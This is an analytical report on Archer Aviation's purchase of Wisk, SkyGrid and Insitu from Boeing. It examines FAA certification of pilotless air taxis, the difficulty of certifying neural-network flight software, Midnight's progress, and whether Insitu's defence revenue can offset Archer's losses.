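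Wisk has tested the self-flying technology largely apart from its Generation 6 aircraft. Engineers begin with simulations, then connect the real computers and sensors to a simulator on a bench, and finally fly the system in a helicopter. Wisk presents installing the system in Generation 6 as a later step. Using a helicopter is sensible because it exposes the radar to real traffic without depending on a new airframe. But a helicopter vibrates and manoeuvres differently from Generation 6, so Wisk will have to repeat some of the work. Generation 6's ability to avoid other traffic on its own in wing-borne flight seems to be largely untested.

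### What the FAA would have to approve

Generation 6 needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. A type certificate covers the design, and an airworthiness certificate covers each individual aircraft. A production certificate covers the factory's ability to build every aircraft to the design, and an operating certificate covers the operator's procedures and staff training. Wisk has applied for the type certificate but had not received it under Boeing.

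A type certificate would cover only part of what makes Wisk's aircraft unusual. The FAA would also have to accept one person on the ground as pilot in command of several passenger aircraft. It would need standards for that person's training and workload, and for the displays and links in the operations centre. Wisk can reuse some practices from airlines and military drones, but airliners have pilots aboard and military surveillance drones carry no passengers.

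US flight rules also require the people operating an aircraft to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. The FAA would have to agree that Wisk's sensors do this at least as well as a pilot's eyes. The sensors may well do better, since people often fail to spot small aircraft, but Wisk has to prove it for aircraft that broadcast no signal.

Generation 6 might be able to start within the present air traffic control system, because controllers would speak to the supervisor. Airways reported that Wisk wants to use defined routes in controlled environments, which leaves fewer situations to cover. A large fleet would probably need the automated flight rules that Wisk and SkyGrid have been working on, but a small service between a few sites might start without them.

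In October 2023, China's aviation regulator gave a type certificate to EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless two-seat aircraft, showing that a regulator can approve a passenger aircraft with no pilot if it is satisfied with the limits on its use. The FAA does not have to follow that decision, and Wisk's aircraft is larger, faster and meant for longer trips among other traffic.

### Why learned software is harder to certify

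Developers of flight-critical software normally trace each requirement to the code that meets it, then test that code. This doesn't work well for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on often millions of numbers set during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement such as "give way to gliders". An engineer could inspect every number and still not know what the network will do over a city in haze.

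Testing a neural network on many examples helps, but not enough. If a network detects the other aircraft in all of a million test images, its true miss rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three in a million. If the aircraft met one such case an hour and every miss caused a collision, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3,000 times the limit for airliners. Other sensors would catch many of the misses, but developers would have to show that those sensors don't fail in the same conditions as the network.

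The result also holds only if the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter. Boeing (2024), in slides for a talk on airspace autonomy, listed this among the main problems. A network trained on images of clear Californian skies may do worse in Houston. It may also have learned to rely on a false clue, such as the bright background behind most aircraft in the training images. Boeing called for assurances "beyond test-set accuracy" in safety-critical uses. One possibility is to use formal methods to prove that a network's output stays within certain bounds for a range of inputs. Another is to have a person make the decision, using the model's output as advice, much as a supervisor could use ZEE.

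The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned software, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning software, which keeps changing in use. The FAA favoured starting with lower-risk uses and building on that experience. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance the same year for machine learning that assists people or works with them, and left more independent systems for later. EASA wants developers to show, among other things, that their training data cover the conditions in which the system will operate.

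A learned version of Wisk's decision software would be one of the harder cases to certify under either approach, because it would be flight-critical and would have to act without human help whenever the link failed.

Some people in the industry are more optimistic. Jon Hanlon of the drone delivery company Zipline told the NBAA, a US business aviation association, that a "static set of code" drawing on machine learning could fly an aircraft at least as safely as a person. He may be right. If the code is frozen, engineers can test the same software that later flies, which removes one serious problem. But they would still have to prove how rarely that software fails, and Zipline's drones carry parcels rather than people.

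Archer seems to want the option of running learned software on board. Archer's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA was integrating a computing platform for "autonomy-ready flight systems". Such a computer could run a large neural network, but it would not make the network any easier to certify. Wisk's rule-based approach looks like the quicker way to get a pilotless passenger aircraft approved, even if it fits less well with Archer's emphasis on AI.

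### Where Midnight stands

Midnight is much closer to approval than Generation 6, mainly because it has a pilot. Archer announced with its 2025 results that the FAA had accepted all of Archer's "means of compliance" for Midnight, which are the methods for showing that the aircraft meets each requirement. Archer still has to use those methods to show that Midnight meets the requirements.

The market survey certificate that allowed Archer to start flying in Los Angeles covers only conventional flights from runways, according to Ryan's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026). On 21 November a piloted Midnight took off from the runway at Hawthorne, flew one loop around the airport and landed less than three minutes later. AIN's *Archer’s Midnight eVTOL Prototype Makes First Flight in Los Angeles* (2026) reports that it reached about 1,000 feet and more than 100 knots.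 The same pre-production prototype, which takes off and lands like an ordinary aeroplane, flew between Salinas and Monterey in July.

These flights test the batteries, the motors and the handling in forward flight. They also let Archer practise working with controllers in busy airspace. But they don't include taking off vertically and then changing to wing-borne flight, the manoeuvre that makes an air taxi useful in a city.

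That change is difficult because a wing's lift depends on the square of its speed. At half the speed needed to support the whole aircraft, the wing carries only a quarter of the weight at the same angle. The propellers must hold up the other three-quarters while also pushing the aircraft forward. As the aircraft accelerates, the flight-control software has to keep adjusting the propellers' tilt and power so that the total lift stays close to the aircraft's weight.

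Archer has yet to complete this transition with a pilot in a prototype that matches its production design. On 9 November Goldstein told investors that the company would do so by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026). The aircraft had been flying faster with each test. Archer must complete the transition before it can seek market survey approval for vertical flights. *Archer Aviation's eVTOL Air Taxi Flies in LA Area* (Daleo, 2026) also lists it among the things Archer must prove before commercial service.

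Archer has already postponed its first passenger flights from 2026 to 2027. Goldstein intends to be the first passenger, and other passengers would follow under market survey certification. These flights would be demonstrations, not routine commercial service.

A federal pilot programme for eVTOL aircraft may allow some commercial flights earlier. But Ryan reported that Greg Bowles, policy chief at Archer's competitor Joby, expects such flights to depend on substantial testing by FAA pilots. If the FAA holds Archer to the same condition, the programme will not save Archer much time. The first paying passengers could instead fly in Abu Dhabi, where the regulator is considering Midnight for a restricted type certificate, according to the aviation site Avi-Go.

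| | Midnight | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in command | Pilot aboard | Supervisor on the ground |
| Known flights | Piloted vertical flights and runway flights | Hover in December 2025 |
| Transition to wing-borne flight | Not yet with a pilot in a production-standard prototype | None announced |
| FAA type certificate | In the last phase | Application made, earlier stage |

Midnight's slow progress towards certification is a useful guide to Generation 6's prospects. Archer made Midnight a piloted aircraft to avoid the problems of autonomy, but it still has no type certificate. Wisk faces most of the same work on batteries, motors and the transition between vertical and forward flight, and must also prove that Generation 6 can fly safely without a pilot.

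### Which aircraft should get the technology

Archer could continue Generation 6 as a separate air taxi. This would keep the work done for Wisk's FAA application, and the aircraft's computers, sensors and backup systems already fit Wisk's self-flying software. But Archer would have to pay for two air taxi programmes. Generation 6 carries four passengers, the same as Midnight, and has a slightly shorter range and a lower cruising speed. Its advantage is that it would save the cost of pilots, but only after the FAA approves it.

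Moving the technology into Midnight would be cheaper in some ways. Archer could use one factory and one supply chain, and the seat that the pilot no longer needs could hold a fifth passenger. That would raise the number of paying passengers per flight by 25%, as long as the extra sensors and computers don't use up the weight allowance for that passenger. But engineers would have to adapt Wisk's software to Midnight's controls and the ways the aircraft can fail, add sensors and backup equipment, and get the FAA to approve the changes.

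Archer would be unwise to make large changes to Midnight before it has its first type certificate, because this could reopen questions the FAA has already settled. It could add Wisk's self-flying technology gradually afterwards. Wisk's detection system might first warn a pilot about nearby traffic, while engineers compare its proposed manoeuvres with what the pilot does. Archer would learn from flights on real passenger routes while a pilot could still step in.

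Archer has chosen to start with Halo and Thunder and leave the air taxi for later. Wisk's equipment should suit this plan fairly well, since Wisk designed it for both military and civil use. A military customer can accept more risk when nobody is aboard, and regular use should expose faults that simulations miss.

But military use would not prove that the technology is safe enough for passengers. Suppose that 100 aircraft each fly 500 hours a year for three years without a serious software failure. Those 150,000 hours would be evidence of a failure rate below about one in 50,000 hours, which is still 20,000 times the airliner limit. Thunder's missions, such as accompanying Apache attack helicopters, would also differ from an air taxi's. Archer would still need the design analysis, and the FAA would still apply its air taxi standards.

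Demand is also in some doubt. In *July/August 2026 Letter*, the aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia (2026) wrote that he had "no idea" what the new military aircraft from air taxi companies can do that existing rotorcraft and drones can't. Archer would answer that armed forces want an uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside their helicopters, but it has not yet won a contract to supply one. If no one buys Halo or Thunder, Wisk's technology will get little of the use that is supposed to make it more robust.

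Starting with Halo is probably still the best choice for a company with Archer's finances. Midnight isn't ready to fly without a pilot, and Generation 6 would need years of spending before it earned anything. But starting with Halo delays pilotless passenger service, because engineers working on a military aircraft are not completing an FAA application for an air taxi. Meanwhile, Boeing has a licence to the technology and can pursue its own uses for it.

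Archer has not announced what it will do with Generation 6, but since the deal closed, the aircraft has looked more likely to be used for developing technology than to become a separate product. According to AIN, Archer expects its acquisitions to speed up work on Midnight, Halo and Thunder, a list that does not include Generation 6.

Archer could keep flying Generation 6 at Hollister as a test aircraft without paying for a production line or an airline operation. It could then test Wisk's software in wing-borne flight before adapting the software to Midnight. But if Archer also stops work on the FAA application, it will give up the most advanced attempt to certify a pilotless passenger aircraft in the United States, and it will have to repeat much of that work to certify a pilotless Midnight later.

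## Whether Insitu's revenue can support Archer's losses

Insitu is too small to support Archer on its own. Archer was heading for operating losses of about $780 million a year before it bought the three Boeing businesses, while Insitu's revenue is a little over $200 million. Even at a high profit margin, Insitu's profit would cover less than a tenth of those losses. Insitu could cover more if it grew quickly, but growth costs money at first, and Archer does not expect to deliver its own military aircraft until 2029.

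### What Insitu sells

The US military sorts drones into five groups, mainly by weight. Insitu's ScanEagle belongs to Group 2 (up to 55 pounds) and its Integrator to Group 3 (up to 1,320 pounds). Both are far smaller than the MQ-9 Reaper, a Group 5 drone that needs a runway.

Integrator has a range of 2,000 nautical miles and ten payload bays, according to Archer Aviation's August letter. Customers can fill the bays with cameras, radio relays or equipment for intercepting and jamming signals. DroneXL (2026) reports that the aircraft can navigate by camera and change radio frequency automatically if an enemy jams its signals. A kit called FLARES can lift the aircraft vertically, so it can operate from a small ship.

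DroneXL describes Integrator's appeal as the capabilities of a Group 4 or 5 drone at the cost of a Group 3 one. That may be fair for watching a stretch of sea all day, but less so for jobs that need heavy payloads, since Integrator carries up to 50 pounds and a Reaper can carry more than 3,000.

Insitu's rivals include Textron, which makes the Aerosonde, and Shield AI, which makes the V-BAT. Both aircraft can also fly from ships. Insitu's main advantage is probably that many forces already own its equipment and would have to retrain crews and replace ground stations and spare parts if they changed supplier.

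### How the contracts earn money

Insitu sells aircraft, maintains them for their owners, and also flies its own aircraft for customers who want surveillance without buying drones. Its largest known recent contract, with the US Navy, covered the first two kinds of work. The original award of $160.3 million paid for training, engineering, repairs and field staff, according to Defense Daily. GovCon Wire dates it to 2022. The Navy later raised the limit several times to buy aircraft:

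| Award | Amount added ($ million) | Blackjacks | ScanEagles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract, 2022 | 160.3 | 0 | 0 |
| First hardware addition | 191.8 | 13 | 25 |
| September 2024 | 32.0 | 4 | 20 |
| February 2025 | 102.4 | 21 | 47 |
| Total | 486.5 | 38 | 92 |

The additions come from Defense Daily, UAS Vision's *Insitu Gets $32M US Navy ScanEagle Contract* and ASDNews' *Insitu Awarded $102,353,293 Modification to Previously-Awarded firm-fixed-price, IDIQ Contract* (2025). Blackjack is the military name for an earlier version of Integrator. Some of the aircraft were for foreign governments that buy through the US military.

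The $486.5 million is the most the Navy could order. The Navy committed money only when it placed each order, so Insitu may have received much less. If the Navy had ordered the full amount over about four years, the contract would have brought in about $120 million a year, roughly 60% of Insitu's present revenue.

The work was due to finish in June 2026, two months before Archer signed the purchase agreement. It is not clear what has replaced it. The Navy has bought Insitu's hardware and services without competition, according to a US government notice, *PMA-263 Common Hardware and Sustainment Services*. That makes sense for spare parts and upgrades that only Insitu can supply.

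Insitu's newest arrangement with the Navy is more competitive. In May 2026 the Navy selected it to provide surveillance flights for the Navy, the Marine Corps and other US government customers. According to Insitu's announcement, it will own and operate the drones but has to compete with the other selected companies for each order, so the selection doesn't guarantee it any revenue. Insitu also has to pay for the aircraft before they earn any money, and it probably bears much of the cost when one crashes.

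Canada offers steadier income. Insitu has a three-year support contract with the Canadian government, worth C$79.6 million and running to March 2029, according to CanadaBuys' *Blackjack Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems In-Service Support*. At an assumed exchange rate of 72 US cents, that is about $19 million a year, nearly a tenth of Insitu's revenue. But the base award, which covers programme management and airworthiness work, is only $8.6 million, and the rest is further budget, according to ASDNews' *Insitu Awarded $8.6M Services Contract by Canada Armed Forces* (2026).

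ASDNews also calls Blackjack a "former" programme of record in the United States. A programme of record has its own approved place in the defence budget, which makes future orders easier to predict. Insitu can still sell the improved Integrator to US forces, but it has to win each order separately.

Many of these contracts have fixed prices, so Insitu's profit depends on controlling its costs. If Insitu agrees to do a job for $10 million and expects it to cost $8.5 million, its expected margin is 15%. If costs run 10% over, the margin falls to 6.5%. If the job costs less than expected, Insitu keeps the savings.

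Goldstein has said Insitu's revenue mostly reflects sales from years ago. Old sales can bring in support work for a long time, but that work will shrink if customers retire their aircraft and buy from someone else. Insitu's order backlog (the value of orders received but not yet completed) would show how much of its 2027 revenue is already secure. Archer did not include that figure in its August letter.

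### How profitable Insitu is

Archer calls Insitu profitable but has not disclosed its profit, and Boeing has until 30 January 2027 to supply audited accounts.

The revenue figure is also uncertain. In its letter, Archer reports "$200M+ annualized revenue" for Insitu, based on current results and on estimates. Companies usually annualise revenue by scaling up a shorter period, so a quarter with $50 million of sales becomes $200 million a year, even if the next quarter brings in only $30 million. Insitu's revenue can vary between quarters because it delivers aircraft in batches, though its support work should even this out somewhat.

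Insitu's profit could also change now that Boeing no longer owns it. Boeing may have supplied insurance, computer systems and legal work for less than Insitu would pay elsewhere once Boeing's temporary services end. Archer may also have to wait for part of the revenue, because Insitu's Abu Dhabi affiliate has not yet been transferred to it.

On Archer Aviation's August call, Gupta predicted that Insitu would pay for itself, by which she meant that it would have positive free cash flow, or cash left after paying for its operations and equipment. Avi-Go's *Archer Aviation Rises 11%* (2026) reported that this cash would let Archer as a whole fund itself, a much larger claim that Gupta did not make.

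### Archer's losses and cash

Archer lost $274.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the $129.9 million it reported for the same quarter of 2025. It lost about $756 million in the first nine months of 2026, already more than the $618.2 million that Archer (2026) reported for all of 2025.

The loss per share rose more slowly, from 20 to 35 cents, because Archer had more shares. Dividing each loss by the loss per share gives about 650 million shares in the third quarter of 2025 and 785 million a year later, an increase of about a fifth before Boeing received any shares in the deal.

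Net loss overstates how much cash Archer uses, since it includes costs such as paying staff in shares. Analysts had expected a third-quarter loss of 24 cents a share, and 24/7 Wall St. attributed most of the difference between that and the actual loss to share-based pay, the cost of warrants for the carmaker Stellantis, acquisition expenses and litigation. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out several costs of this kind, so it is a better guide to routine operating spending. Four quarters of adjusted EBITDA losses at $195 million, the midpoint of Archer's fourth-quarter forecast, would total $780 million.

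That forecast almost certainly excludes Insitu. Archer published it three weeks before the closing, along with a revenue forecast of $5 million to $6 million, but Insitu should bring in about $17 million in December alone. Archer's next results may therefore show a large rise in revenue that does not come from air taxis or AI.

Adjusted EBITDA also leaves out spending on buildings and equipment, which rose 55% in a year. Archer's cash and short-term investments, which do reflect this spending, fell from about $2.0 billion at the end of 2025 to about $1.8 billion at the end of March and about $1.6 billion at the end of June. Archer has therefore been using roughly $200 million a quarter, close to its adjusted EBITDA loss.

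At the end of September Archer had $785.1 million in cash and equivalents. That is about half the total from three months earlier, but it appears to leave out short-term investments, which the earlier totals include. If Archer kept spending at the same rate and raised little new money in those three months, it had about $1.4 billion in all, enough to last seven more quarters at that rate, until mid-2028.

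### How much of the loss Insitu could cover

Insitu's margin is unknown, so the table uses three assumed values. The first row is the most cautious, and probably also the most typical, since large US defence contractors often earn around 10% on their sales.

| Assumed margin | Yearly profit on $200 million | Share of a $780 million loss | Revenue needed to cover a tenth of the loss | Revenue needed to cover a quarter |
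|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | 2.6% | $780 million | $1.95 billion |
| 20% | $40 million | 5.1% | $390 million | $975 million |
| 30% | $60 million | 7.7% | $260 million | $650 million |

At a 20% margin, a year's profit from Insitu would cover less than three weeks of Archer's losses. To cover a full year's losses at that margin, Insitu would need annual revenue of $3.9 billion, more than nineteen times what it has now.

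These figures leave out Wisk and SkyGrid, whose costs Archer now has to pay as well. Neither Archer nor Boeing has said what they cost to run. On the other side, Archer expects its December job cuts to save $150 million to $190 million a year. The yearly change in Archer's loss is roughly

change = W − S − I

where W is the cost of running Wisk and SkyGrid before the cuts, S is the saving and I is Insitu's profit. With a saving of $150 million to $190 million and a profit of $20 million to $60 million, Archer's loss stays flat if W is somewhere between $170 million and $250 million. If W is lower, the loss shrinks.

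This makes Gupta's forecast of "relatively flat" cash burn fairly believable. If Wisk spent Boeing's 2022 investment of $450 million evenly over three years, it used $150 million a year. Its costs may have risen since, as it built and began flying Generation 6. But most of the improvement in this calculation comes from the job cuts, which would save at least two and a half times as much as Insitu earns. The cuts will cost $20 million to $30 million, which could use up Insitu's first year of profit if its margin is 10%.

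Goldstein's more ambitious goal is for Insitu to "meaningfully offset" spending on Midnight, but he gave no number. If that means offsetting a tenth of Archer's $780 million loss, Insitu would have to nearly double its revenue if its margin were 20%, or nearly quadruple it if its margin were 10%.

The February 2025 addition to Insitu's Navy contract allowed up to $102.4 million for 68 aircraft with their equipment, spares and training, or about $1.5 million each. At that price, another $190 million of revenue a year would require selling about 126 more aircraft annually. The three hardware additions to the Navy contract covered 130 aircraft altogether, so Insitu would need to find new customers for almost that many every year, on top of its existing sales.

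In August, Goldstein mentioned fivefold growth, though not as a forecast. That would bring revenue to $1 billion, which at a 20% margin would produce $200 million, about a quarter of Archer's current losses. But reaching it in five years would take average growth of 38% a year.

Fast growth can also use up cash at first, because Insitu has to buy engines, cameras and other parts months before customers pay for finished aircraft. Suppose each extra dollar of yearly sales ties up 25 cents in parts and unpaid customer invoices. Doubling revenue from $200 million to $400 million would then tie up $50 million. At a 20% margin, Insitu would earn $80 million but have $30 million left, compared with $40 million if it had not grown. The benefit would come a year later, once growth slowed. Advance payments from customers would reduce the strain on cash, but developing the new products Goldstein wants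 would add to it.

Growing Insitu rapidly in 2027 partly conflicts with using its cash for Midnight that year. Insitu could help Archer in 2028 or 2029 if the growth succeeds, but before then Archer will probably have to choose how much of Insitu's cash to reinvest in Insitu.

### Omen, Halo and Thunder

Archer already earns some money from defence without Insitu. In November 2025 it agreed to supply electric powertrains for Omen, an uncrewed aircraft that Anduril is developing with EDGE Group, a defence company in the United Arab Emirates. According to Archer (2025), this was its first sale of the technology to another company. Archer developed the technology for Midnight, so each sale helps to recover money it has already spent. Archer can also make these sales before the FAA approves Midnight.

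Archer delivered the first engines and battery packs for Omen in the third quarter. These deliveries helped its revenue beat analysts' expectations, but total revenue was only $5.1 million. Some of that presumably came from Hawthorne Airport, which had driven the growth in the previous quarter. Archer's forecast for the fourth quarter suggests that it did not expect a jump in deliveries. Omen could become a good business if Anduril and EDGE build many aircraft, but for now it is much smaller than Insitu.

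Halo and Thunder, which share an airframe, could bring in far more per aircraft. Archer will build the basic aircraft, and Anduril will add the military equipment and sell the result as Thunder. This spares Archer some of the cost of developing and selling a weapon system, but Anduril will presumably keep the revenue from its part. Archer plans to sell Halo directly for work such as search and rescue and supplying offshore energy platforms. Goldstein said in August that it had an early customer.

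Neither version can do much to offset Archer's losses before deliveries start in 2029, and the schedule leaves little room for delay. By November, Archer was planning the first full-scale flight for late 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St. A delay of a few months would push that flight into 2028. If Archer eventually earned $2 million on each aircraft, it would need to deliver nearly 100 a year to cover a quarter of its current losses.

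A military development contract could help sooner, because governments often pay part of the cost of designing an aircraft they want. In its letter for the first quarter of 2026, Archer said it expected a "phased program award" for the aircraft later in the year, but it had not won one by early December. Even $50 million a year in government development funding would exceed Insitu's profit at a 20% margin. A contract would also be better evidence of demand than Archer's estimate of a $100 billion market.

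### How investors judged the deal

Archer's shares rose 12% on 10 August, the day of the announcement, and another 11% the next day, after the earnings call on which Gupta described Insitu's revenue and cash flow. A general rise in the market cannot explain the second increase, because Joby's shares fell 2% that day, while EHang and a large fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 barely moved, according to Avi-Go.

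| Date (2026) | Archer share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | $6.26 | Deal announced |
| 11 August | $6.93 | First trading day after the earnings call |
| 12 October to 10 November | $3.80 to $4.81 | |
| 10 November | about $4.70 | First trading day after third-quarter results |
| 1 December | $3.51 | Sale closed |

Investors' first reaction implied a high value for what Archer was buying. Before the announcement, Archer's shares traded at about $5.59, which valued the company at about $4.4 billion. At $6.93 a share, and counting the shares Boeing would receive, the combined company was worth about $6.5 billion. That $2.1 billion difference is more than ten times Insitu's yearly revenue. Some of it probably reflects Archer's quarterly results, but investors also seem to have been paying for future growth, Wisk's technology or Boeing's support.

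Four Archer insiders sold $1.4 million of shares between 17 and 20 August, according to Earnings Feed's *ACHR*. That was a tiny part of the company, and executives often sell to pay tax or under plans made months earlier, so the sales are weak evidence of what they thought of the deal.

By mid-October the shares had fallen to $4.81 or less, at least 23% below their price on the day of the announcement. The Nasdaq Composite reached a record in October, so the wider market does not explain this part of the fall. The cause is unclear. Archer's spending was rising, and it had yet to complete Midnight's piloted transition or win a military contract, but investors had known about most of these problems in August.

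The market did turn against Archer in November. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its record, as investors sold shares connected with AI. Presenting itself as a physical AI company may have hurt Archer, but its shares would probably have fallen anyway, since nervous investors often sell shares in unprofitable companies.

As a rough estimate, if Archer's shares normally move twice as much as the Nasdaq, the index's 12% fall would account for a 24% fall in Archer's shares. They actually lost 44% between 10 August and 1 December, so on this assumption the market explains at most about half of the decline. Even this estimate is generous, because the 12% is measured from the index's October peak and ignores any rise between August and October.

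Third-quarter results explain little of the rest of the fall in Archer's share price. The shares fell only about 2% the day after Archer published the results, recovering from a low of $4.34 earlier that day (Williams, 2026, *Archer Aviation (NYSE:ACHR) Stock Falls 2.3% Following Weak Earnings*). The job cuts came after the closing, so they cannot explain any of the fall up to 1 December.

Investors may have expected Archer to sell more shares soon, since it can use Boeing's $55 million commitment only alongside a large share offering before April 2027. Shareholders who expect a large offering often sell beforehand. There is no direct evidence that they did so here, but it would be consistent with the share price continuing to fall after the results and as the deal moved towards completion.

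The share price is therefore a poor measure of whether Insitu was worth buying. The rise in August shows that investors welcomed the deal, but the later fall reflects both doubts about Archer and a weaker market. Even at $3.51 a share, Archer was worth about $3.3 billion, roughly $2 billion more than its estimated cash and short-term investments. Investors therefore still placed considerable value on its aircraft and businesses.

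### What more funding could cost

The lower share price makes it more expensive for Archer to fund the years before Halo and Thunder bring in money. If Archer starts with $1.4 billion at the end of September 2026 and keeps using $200 million a quarter until the end of 2029, it would need about $1.2 billion more. This assumes that savings from job cuts pay for Wisk and SkyGrid, and that Midnight brings in little profit by then. Archer would want to raise the money well before its cash ran out.

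To cover the $1.2 billion shortfall by selling shares at $3.51, Archer would have to issue about 342 million, increasing its share count by 36%. At the August price of $6.26, it would have had to issue 192 million, an increase of 20%. If Insitu earned $40 million a year and reinvested none of it, it would contribute about $123 million by the end of 2029, roughly a tenth of the shortfall. Archer could then sell about 35 million fewer shares at $3.51, less than a quarter of the number it gave Boeing for the three businesses.

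Archer could reduce the amount by delaying some of its air taxi plans, stopping development of Generation 6 or finding a government to pay for more of Halo. Midnight could also begin earning money sooner than this calculation assumes, particularly in the United Arab Emirates. But Archer would have to spend more on opening new routes and building more aircraft before it could earn much from Midnight.
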